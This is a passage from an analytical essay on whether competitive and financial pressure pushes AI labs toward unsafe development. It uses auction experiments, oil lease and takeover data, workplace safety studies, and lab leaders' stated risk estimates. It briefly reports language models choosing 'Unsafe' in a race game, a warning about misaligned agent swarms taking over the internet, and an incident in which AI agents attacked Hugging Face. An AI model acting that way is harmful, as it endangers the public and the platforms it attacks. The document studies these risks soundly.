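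Overbidding may also depend on how people think about the uncertainty. Ngangoué and Schotter (2022), in *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, compared ordinary common-value auctions with strategically equivalent ones in which the uncertainty was about probabilities. People overbid substantially in the first kind but bid roughly in line with theory in the second. An investor might therefore overbid less by estimating how likely a lab is to earn a given sum than by guessing the sum directly. With AGI, however, investors have to estimate both the probability and the sum.

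### Who is left after the bankruptcies

Kagel and colleagues (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, found that average profits became positive once bidders gained experience and the worst overbidders went bankrupt, though profits stayed far below what theory predicts. Individual learning and the departure of the worst bidders can both raise the average. Suppose four bidders lose $5 each per auction and six make $1 each, for an average loss of $1.40. If the four go bankrupt, the average becomes a $1 profit without any bidder having learned.

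Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006) studied this selection in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*. Bankrupt bidders dropped out, and people who had earned less were less likely to return for later sessions, so the experienced bidders were not representative of the beginners. Standard statistical corrections failed to detect this bias, but differences that the researchers had built into the experiment revealed it. Beginners with low scores on college entrance tests were more prone to the winner's curse, as were women and students of economics or business.

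In these experiments, optimistic bidders win the auctions and later drop out when they go bankrupt. Bankruptcy is less likely to remove the most over-optimistic AI companies because, unlike these bidders, they can raise new money and keep making losses for years if investors still believe their forecasts. Bankruptcy would also come too late if a company had already released a dangerous system.

### Contests and overconfident entry

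People also overspend in contests where the losers pay too. In theory, rational bidders in an all-pay auction together spend no more than the prize is worth, on average. Uri Gneezy and Rann Smorodinsky tested this in *All-Pay Auctions: An Experimental Study* (2006) and found drastic overbidding. In the early rounds, larger groups spent much more in total than smaller ones. This difference disappeared after a few rounds, but the groups kept overbidding.

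If companies behave the same way, a race for AI could waste more money than contest theory predicts, even if everyone knows what the prize is worth.

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied people's confidence in their own ability. Players chose whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. In some rounds the ranking depended on chance, and in others on the players' skill at puzzles or trivia.

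More people entered when skill decided the ranking. The effect was strongest when the researchers had said in advance that skill would matter, so the people who volunteered tended to be confident in their own skill. These volunteers did not allow enough for their rivals having volunteered for the same reason. Many entrants expected the group as a whole to lose money but thought they would make a profit themselves.

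This resembles the mistake a lab makes when it values AGI correctly but overestimates its own chance of building it first. It also supports one part of the selection explanation, since a competition advertised as a test of skill attracts people who overestimate their own skill. But the players risked only their own money, so the experiment does not show whether such people also take more risks with safety.

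### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

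The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. If the two were level, they split the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. For someone who had always played Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Someone who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that chance.

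The researchers preregistered two main predictions. The first was that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. The second was that people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice of gambles, would predict how often they played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, the share of Unsafe choices was 56 per cent in both versions. It was 64 per cent in the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added after seeing the first results.

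The rules help to explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 points. In the riskiest version, the player has a 10 per cent chance of losing those points, so the move is worth about 99 points on average. In the 60 per cent version, it is worth about 103. Both averages are far above 59, so the maximum risk barely affects the temptation to take a small lead.

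The clearest other pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. After a round in which a player had chosen Safe and the two were about level, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were roughly 80 per cent higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe. This may overstate the effect of the rival's move. In a second analysis, which allowed each pair to have its own general level of risk-taking, the link was less than half as strong and was not quite statistically significant.

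The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the player behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

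These results fit competitive pressure better than selection. People seemed to respond to what their rival did. The gamble they chose beforehand did not predict their behaviour, though it should have if the race had simply revealed who liked taking risks. People who played Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to play it again later, which may reflect a lasting difference between players, but the link was weak.

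But the experiment did not fully test either explanation. Everyone knew the exact risk, so nobody could win by underestimating it, and no investors decided who could compete. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less often people would play Unsafe without one.

The setback in the game also differs greatly from a catastrophe that harms everyone. It affects only a player who wins or ties, and a player who always chooses Safe is protected however reckless the rival is. A careful lab has no such protection from a disaster that another lab causes. If the risk were shared, some people might therefore see less point in being careful, while others might be more careful to avoid hurting others.

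The rules also give losing players a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. A player too far behind to catch up can't suffer a setback, so Unsafe pays more in each round. A real lab in last place, however, could still cause an accident.

### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game and compared them with the people in the original experiment. They found that human winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The race therefore rewarded unsafe behaviour, as expected given that Unsafe steps are longer.

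Seven models played 60 player-races each. Over the first five rounds, their share of Unsafe choices ranged widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73–83% |

Similar average rates of Unsafe choices could come from different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, did little to predict the model's. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

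In a separate test, the researchers told models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. But people's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with Unsafe play. A simulation that uses language models in place of company leaders could therefore make selection look far more powerful than it is, because the models follow the character descriptions in their instructions.

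The models may not always have understood the game either. The researchers checked this in detail with an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the expected payoff correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Stronger models may do better, but sensible-looking moves do not prove that a model understood the race.

The researchers also ran races between three, four and five copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model played Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results do little to settle whether adding competitors makes a race more dangerous, a question on which theoretical race models give different answers.

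### From students to companies

Unlike a student, a company has a board, advisers and far more money at stake. Bazerman and Samuelson expected groups to bid better than individuals because groups can pool their members' estimates, but did not test this. Pooling helps only if people form their estimates separately, so it does not help a board whose directors all rely on the chief executive's forecast.

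Higher stakes give people more reason to think carefully, and a company can pay for analysis that a student can't. Dyer and colleagues estimated that their executives could have earned nearly $100 for three hours' work, a trivial amount compared with a construction contract. In Charness and Levin's experiment, people bid with money the researchers had given them, and conversations afterwards suggested that some would have gambled less with their own. But the founders of an AI lab also spend mostly other people's money, so this feature of the experiment may be more realistic than it seems.

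Experience can teach people to avoid the winner's curse, but mainly in the setting where they gained that experience. Charness and Levin note that the most experienced bidders in Kagel and Levin's auctions avoided it. They also cite Glenn Harrison and John List, who found that experienced traders mostly avoided the curse in familiar roles but often suffered it in unfamiliar ones. A bidder in an experiment learns the true value within minutes and tries again, while an AI lab may wait years to learn whether a large compute order was a mistake.

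Dyer and colleagues predict that the winner's curse will be strongest when a market is new or its participants change often. By that reasoning, an experienced cloud company should judge the value of an ordinary data centre fairly well, but be more likely to overpay for one that makes sense only if AGI arrives soon.

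## Evidence from oil leases, takeovers and earlier investment booms

Oil companies bid for drilling rights repeatedly and with far more at stake than players in an experiment, so they had a better chance to learn about the winner's curse. Records of their bids, along with evidence from takeovers, a licence auction and two investment booms, help show whether the most eager bidders win and then lose money. Other studies examine whether companies become less safe when money is short. None of these studies follows the same companies from an overpriced purchase to a cut in safety.

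### Oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described the winner's curse in 1971. They had noticed that oil companies earned a lower return in the Gulf of Mexico than a local credit union would have paid, even though the Gulf held plenty of oil and gas. They attributed the low returns to the winner's curse, and *On Competitive Bidding* later supported their explanation with a mathematical model.

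Low returns across an industry are weak evidence of the winner's curse, because the companies might have been unlucky or misjudged their costs. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, examined 1,200 leases in waters off Louisiana and Texas that the US government sold between 1954 and 1969. For each lease, they estimated the value of the oil and gas it produced and subtracted drilling costs, royalties and the winning bid.

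In 1972 dollars, the winners made a total of $1.95 billion, before tax and the cost of surveys. As a group, then, they did not lose money, but their results varied widely:

| Company | Leases won | Average profit on leases won | Average profit if it had won every lease it bid on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 164 | $3.25m | $5.09m |
| Standard Oil of California | 125 | $1.57m | $5.76m |
| Gulf | 64 | $4.52m | $4.64m |
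| Forest | 57 | −$0.17m | $3.81m |
| Texaco | 44 | −$8.50m | −$1.18m |
| All bidders | 1,200 | $1.63m | $3.76m |

The last column assumes that each company paid what it had offered. For all bidders together, the leases they won were less than half as profitable as the leases they bid on, which is the pattern the engineers described.

Texaco lost $374 million because it consistently valued tracts too highly, though the ones it won were good enough on average. Bad luck does not explain the loss, since Texaco would have lost money even if it had won every lease it wanted. Forest also lost money, but its bids look sensible and it was probably unlucky.

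Texaco's optimism did not make it the dominant company in the Gulf. It won 34 per cent of the leases it bid on, compared with 30 per cent for all bidders, while Shell won almost four times as many leases as Texaco and made a profit on them. When Texaco bid jointly with Standard Oil of Indiana, the two made $1.7 million per lease, perhaps because the partner's estimates corrected Texaco's. These results count against the idea that the most over-optimistic company ends up in the lead. But the government had more than a thousand leases to sell, so many companies could win, whereas the race for AGI may have very few winners.

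Many other companies also seem to have bid too much. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau recalculated each company's profit as if it had raised or lowered all its bids by the same percentage while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Most would have earned more by bidding less. Standard Oil of California would have earned the most by bidding 30 per cent of what it did, which would have raised its profit from $196 million to $358 million.

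On unexplored tracts with seven or more bidders, the winners lost money on average. Kagel and Levin's experienced bidders also lost money in large groups, but unlike the oil companies, they knew how many rivals they were bidding against. An oil company that expected three rivals on a tract and faced eight would have bid too high even if it understood the winner's curse.

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, dealt with this problem by counting the large companies active near each tract. Oil companies employed scouts to watch rivals' surveys, so a bidder could have known roughly which companies were interested in an area. The researchers then compared all the tracts that received a bid of a given size with the tracts that a bid of that size won. The tracts won were worth less, by an average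 of $2.73 million in 1982 dollars where up to six large companies were active and $6.13 million where more than six were.

Most of the large companies allowed for this. On the more contested tracts, they typically bid about a third of what the tracts they won turned out to be worth. Average profits were about the same on more and less contested tracts, whereas companies that ignored the winner's curse should have done worse where they faced more rivals. The companies did overbid on some of the less contested tracts because they overestimated their value. Texaco was again an exception, since it bid more than its tracts were worth on average even before allowing for the curse.

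Bidders did badly against better-informed rivals. When a tract lay next to an earlier discovery, companies that already owned a neighbouring lease knew much more about what was there than other bidders did. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that these companies kept 42 per cent of the value of the tracts they won, after drilling costs, while outsiders kept 6 per cent and roughly broke even. Outsiders lost money when they won a tract that had attracted only one or two bids. An investor who buys shares in an AI lab after its existing backers have declined to buy more has the same reason to worry.

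### Takeovers

A company that buys another usually pays more than its market price. In 1986 the economist Richard Roll proposed that this premium might be a mistake, an idea he called the hubris hypothesis. For example, a company might have a market value of $10 billion and be worth no more under a new owner. Some potential buyers might value it at $8 billion and others at $12 billion. The first group would never bid, because the shareholders would refuse to sell below the market price. Every bid would therefore come from a buyer who had overestimated the company, even if there was only one bidder.

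To test this idea, researchers need to know which managers overrate their own judgement. Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who makes acquisitions?*, looked at what chief executives did with their stock options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. A chief executive's pay and career already depend on the company, so once the share price is well above the fixed price, the cautious choice is to use the option, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they ever held an option into its final year when the share price was at least 40 per cent above the fixed price.

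The study covered 394 large US companies from 1980 to 1994. Overconfident chief executives made at least one acquisition in about 16 per cent of years, compared with 11 per cent for the others. In the three days around the announcement of a bid, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90 per cent if the chief executive was overconfident and 0.12 per cent if not.

Chief executives who kept their options typically lost money by waiting, which suggests that they did not keep them because they knew good news was coming. They preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash and to buy companies in other industries, which does not suggest that they simply enjoyed taking risks. The link between keeping options and making acquisitions also held when Malmendier and Tate compared different chief executives of the same company, so it does not just reflect some companies buying more than others.

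Like optimistic founders, overconfident chief executives tend to think investors pay too little for their shares, so they may give up a deal they cannot pay for in cash. Malmendier and Tate therefore expected the clearest effect in companies with plenty of cash. Overconfidence raised the odds of an acquisition by 97 per cent in those companies and by 55 per cent in the rest, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. By this reasoning, overconfidence could affect a technology company that spends its own profits on AI at least as much as a lab that has to sell shares.

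The share price over three days may be a poor guide to whether a takeover succeeds. *Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2018) studied contests in which at least two companies bid for the same target, and used the losing bidders to estimate how the winners would have done without the takeover. The shares of the 112 winners and 121 losers had performed almost identically for three years before the contests. Over the three years afterwards, the losers' shares did 24 per cent better.

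Because the two groups were so similar beforehand, this is some of the best evidence that winning can be bad for the winner, but it does not show that overpaying was the reason. A winner's curse should be more severe when more companies bid or the winner pays a higher premium, yet the winners did no worse in either case. The targets also cost only about a quarter as much as the winners' total assets, on average, so overpayment alone could explain such a large loss only if the winners had wasted most of the purchase price. They may also have struggled to combine the two businesses.

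Malmendier and colleagues also found that share prices around the announcement did not predict which of these contested takeovers would go badly. This weakens the share-price evidence in the earlier study of overconfident chief executives, but not its finding that such executives made more acquisitions.

The winners took on significantly more debt than the losers after the contest. Winning at a high price can therefore strain a company's finances, even if its managers' view of risk stays the same.

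### The British 3G auction

In the spring of 2000, the British government auctioned five licences to run third-generation (3G) mobile phone networks. Thirteen companies competed over 150 rounds and could see each other's bids. The auction raised £22.5 billion. Telecoms shares then collapsed and the new services arrived late, so many people concluded that the winners had suffered the winner's curse.

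However, some companies that did not win a licence were almost as optimistic. The last bidder to drop out, NTL Mobile, had offered nearly £4 billion, and four of the five winners paid between £4.0 billion and £4.4 billion. A few months later, Japan's NTT DoCoMo, which had not bid, paid £1.2 billion for a fifth of the business that held one of the licences. That price valued the whole business at £6 billion, more than the £4.4 billion its licence had cost. In 2004 DoCoMo agreed to sell its stake for £120 million.

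Klemperer, who helped design the auction, argued that the bids reflected what the industry and its shareholders believed at the time. The evidence fits this explanation better than a severe winner's curse, since outsiders and losing bidders made much the same mistake as the winners. If AI companies are all overoptimistic in the same way, moving money from the most optimistic lab to the next most optimistic would not help much.

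The licences were also worth more to some bidders than to others. All four of Britain's existing mobile operators won one, and each risked losing customers if it could not offer 3G. That gave them a sensible reason to outbid newcomers, just as an established AI lab might pay more for chips to keep its existing customers.

### Ships and railways

Companies can also misjudge how much their rivals will invest. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as grain and iron ore. When ships were earning a lot, owners paid high prices for used ships and ordered many new ones. Those who bought at these times later earned low returns.

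Suppose growing trade creates work for ten more ships. Ten owners see the high freight rates and each orders three. The ships take a year or more to build, so rates stay high in the meantime and the orders look sensible. Then thirty ships arrive when there is work for only ten, and rates fall.

Greenwood and Hanson estimated a model in which shipowners expect strong demand to last longer than it does and partly ignore the ships their rivals will order. The model explained prices and investment only when it included both mistakes. Neither mistake requires one owner to be more optimistic than the rest, so this is not a winner's curse. A lab that forecast AI demand correctly could similarly lose money if it overlooked the data centres its competitors were building.

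In the 1840s, British investors put huge sums into new railways, many of which competed for the same traffic. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. But the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and people kept using the lines long after the original investors had taken their losses.

A boom can therefore benefit the public even when investors lose money. AI could follow the same pattern if labs overspend on data centres that later make computing cheap. But the public would be worse off if those labs then skipped safety tests to save money.

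### Safety when money is short

Airlines offer an early test of whether companies cut safety when money is short. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied data on 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly if they were small. Poor finances could lead an airline to spend less on safety, but bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

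BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports a different pattern at 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 per cent gap between an airline's financial results and its target, in either direction, went with a 7 per cent lower chance of an accident. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to save a little on safety. If so, a lab that could just meet its revenue forecast by releasing a model early might be more worrying than one that had already missed its forecast badly.

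Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used US records of injuries at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's debt relative to its assets was associated with 5.6 per cent more injuries the following year, and 6.5 per cent more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work.

Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in other years, so the result does not simply reflect companies with dangerous factories borrowing more. Injuries rose after debt did, and later debt did not predict earlier injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing. But something else that changed over time, such as the quality of management, could have affected both. The researchers did not treat this comparison as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

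They therefore also looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. To compare the events, they estimated the effect of a change in cash flow of one standard deviation, or about 15 per cent of a company's assets:

| Event | Companies affected | Estimated change in injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| A tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits gained cash | 8.7% lower |
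| The credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt due had less cash | 11.9% higher |
| Rising oil prices in the 2000s | Oil producers had more cash for their other businesses | 8.4% lower |

The actual changes in cash were much smaller than one standard deviation. The tax cut, for example, reduced injuries by only about 2.4 per cent. The credit crisis is the weakest of the three tests, because injury rates at the two groups of companies were already moving differently before it. The oil test covers only 19 companies. Still, all three results point in the same direction, and they count as separate tests because whether a company was affected by one event had almost no connection with whether it was affected by the others.

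These tests help separate financial strain from selection. A tax cut gives a company more money without replacing its managers or changing their beliefs about danger. If injuries then fall, a shortage of money was probably one of the causes.

Safety specialists told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets were an important obstacle to making workplaces safer. Safety spending is an easy target for cuts because it pays off slowly and it is hard to prove that it prevented an accident. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, investigators partly blamed a decision, driven by pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. AI safety tests have the same weakness, since a lab can rarely show that a test prevented a disaster.

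Lenders can add to the pressure. Many loans have covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt, and lenders gain more control over a business that breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became less safe after borrowers broke covenants, and attributes the change to cost-cutting.

Cohn and Wardlaw cite a conflicting study from 2003, in which companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. They point out that its sample was small and that it counted violations instead of injuries.

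### Debt without danger

In a private equity buyout, an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money that the company then has to repay. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell, and stayed lower, after buyouts of US companies listed on the stock market. The drop was between 11 and 15 per cent, according to Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. This result is harder to explain by financial strain, because it suggests that debt doesn't always make companies less safe.

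The companies did not seem to be hiding injuries or getting rid of their most dangerous workplaces. They also broke fewer safety rules after the buyouts, and most job cuts came at workplaces with relatively few injuries. But investment firms may prefer to buy badly run companies where safety is easy to improve.

An earlier draft by Cohn and colleagues found no such improvement when the company was already private before the buyout. It linked the improvement at listed companies to relief from stock market pressure for short-term results. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that coal mines became less safe when they moved from private to listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most.

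Debt may therefore matter less than what owners want from the company. An owner who plans to sell in five years may gain from a safer factory, while a manager who has to report higher profits next quarter may not. This suggests that a lab with modest debts could still be under financial strain if its shareholders expected rapid growth, while a heavily indebted lab with patient owners might have time to finish its tests.

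### Learning from mistakes

Oil companies had unusually good opportunities to learn from their mistakes. Haile, Hendricks and Porter (2010) note in *Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding* that the government has leased offshore tracts since 1954 with few changes to the auction rules. A typical sale of unexplored tracts in the 1950s and 1960s included more than a hundred leases. The government announced every bid, and the winners had about five years to start drilling. Capen told AAPG Explorer in *Bidding Science Saved* that over 35 years he and his colleagues changed only the method of calculation in their bidding model. He said the model gave reasonable forecasts of how many leases they would win and how much they would spend.

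Experience can also make companies less careful. Winners of heavily contested tracts did worse in the later sales that Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied than in the earlier ones. The researchers suggest that companies may have bid cautiously at first, seen high profits, and then bid too much in the late 1960s. Shipowners kept ordering too many ships through several cycles of boom and bust. They could see afterwards that they had bought at the wrong time, but the next boom came years later and under different conditions.

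AI labs order chips and data centres repeatedly, so they could get better at it, but they may get only one chance to judge what AGI is worth and how to build it safely. Even in the oil industry, a single result would not have shown who was bidding badly. Texaco and Forest both lost money, and it took years of production figures and more than a hundred bids from each company to show that Texaco's estimates were too high and that Forest had probably been unlucky.

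Companies also get regular feedback about ordinary accidents. Injuries stop work, raise insurance costs and make hiring harder. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a typical increase in a company's injury rate was associated with a fall of about 6 per cent in its market value, though they could not be sure that the injuries caused it. Companies short of cash seem to have let injuries rise despite these costs. A lab that cuts its testing may see no harm for years, so it gets less warning that it has cut too much.

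## What AI companies and researchers say they believe about payoffs and risks

AI labs have no past catastrophes they can use to estimate how dangerous they are, the way an airline or a factory can use its accident records, so their leaders have to rely on judgement. The selection explanation works only if the people who expect the most from AGI also tend to worry least about its risks.

### What the leaders of five companies expect

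Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, notes that his estimate in June was three to five years. That month he also said AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which would fit a century of change into a decade. He told the Journal that bad regulation would be worse than none, and that people who raise risks should propose solutions.

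Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set targets of an AI research assistant as good as an intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. In July 2026 he said that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had already arrived and that he expected it to be "hugely positive", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. About five weeks later he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that progress on safety would set OpenAI's pace from then on. He did not quantify the danger in these remarks.

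Dario Amodei told Patel in February that he thought there was about an even chance of extremely capable AI within one to three years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In the same essay, he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

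Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, agreed with Altman in July 2026 that the singularity had begun. In June 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quotes these remarks.

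Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight and would raise new safety concerns. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late that year, was much less worried. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes his argument on the Lex Fridman podcast that catastrophic risks were overstated and manageable through gradual development and countermeasures.

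### What the percentages refer to

Some people at AI companies have put a number on the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several of these estimates, but they do not all describe the same event:

| Person | Estimate | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation | *Making Sense of the Death Race* |
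| Dario Amodei, in 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | Human extinction | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, in 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade | Axios |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | *Making Sense of the Death Race* |

Amodei's range includes disasters that humanity would survive, although people often quote it as the chance of extinction. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, gave his estimate as a personal view. He thinks the risk from existing models is low, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), so nearly all of his estimate concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

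None of these figures comes from a calculation that others could check. One expert quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) calls such percentages a "gut feeling". The difference between 10 and 20 per cent may therefore mean very little, though a much larger one, such as between 20 per cent and one in a million, is presumably meaningful.

### How worried other researchers are

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The median answer was 5 per cent, which gives a baseline for judging whether lab leaders worry less than other people who understand AI.

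AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group asked about the chance of outcomes like extinction in four ways. The median answer was 5 per cent for three versions and 10 per cent for the fourth, which asked only about disasters in which people had lost control of AI. Such disasters cannot be more likely than AI disasters of every kind, so the answers are probably accurate only to within about a factor of two.

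Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many questions took the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 researchers, and only about one in seven answered. If others refused for the same reason as Dietterich, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are.

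Researchers sound much less worried about extinction when the question doesn't mention it. Only 3 per cent of AI researchers brought up existential risk in a University College London survey that used open-ended questions, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still name misinformation or job losses when asked what worries them, since those problems are much more likely.

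Specialists in AI safety give far higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in that field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 per cent, with a range of 5 to 95 per cent. The sample probably skews towards higher estimates, because people who think the risk is tiny seldom go to such meetings.

Amodei's figure of 25 per cent equals the median among these specialists and is five times the median among AI researchers. Musk's and Hubinger's figures are also above the researchers' median. If these statements are sincere, investors have given enormous sums to at least two founders who are more worried than a typical researcher. That is evidence against the simplest form of the selection explanation, although people were estimating events that differ too much for an exact comparison.

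The evidence about ordinary lab employees comes mostly from those who choose to speak, and frightened employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to reporters. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that journalists who had talked for months to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI found them increasingly frightened.

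### Whether the same people are hopeful and afraid

Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey had both hopes and fears about superhuman AI. About 68 per cent thought it was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48 per cent of this group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Among those who thought a bad outcome was more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

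These results suggest that many researchers expect AI to be very important but aren't sure whether it will be good or bad. They don't show the correlation that the selection explanation depends on, though. Respondents had to divide 100 per cent among the possible outcomes, so giving more to the good ones left less for the bad ones. They also estimated only how likely a good outcome was, but a founder's bid for capital depends just as much on the size of the gain.

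Koçak and colleagues studied why people disagree about existential risk from AI. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about what is valuable. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun, who expects gradual progress, is less worried.

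In this case, the person who expects less from AI in the near future also fears it less, which is the opposite of what the selection explanation requires. Amodei's worry has also grown along with his expectations. He wrote in September 2026 that he had become convinced in the previous few months that more caution was needed, partly because AI had started to speed up its own development. His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so not all of his extra worry came from expecting more powerful AI.

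Even if every lab leader were both hopeful and afraid, that would not show that hope and fear go together in general. Suppose four potential founders each have a different combination of high or low hopes and high or low fears, so that hope and fear are uncorrelated. The one with low hopes and high fears has no reason to start a lab. If that person stays out, hope and fear have a correlation of +0.5 among the other three, because the only one with high fears also has high hopes.

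Yudkowsky and Soares think something like this happened. They recall that in 2015 some people already feared that aligning a superintelligence would be as hard as launching a rocket, and write that "None of them founded OpenAI." If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the founders of AI labs could be more worried than most researchers but still less worried than the people who decided not to start a lab.

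### Why a worried person might race

It may be reassuring that leaders are both hopeful and afraid. If believing in powerful AI makes people expect both large gains and large dangers, investors who back believers in AGI will also fund people who take the risk seriously. Such people may join a lab to make it safer. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He took up a safety role at OpenAI in September 2026 to help reduce that risk, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

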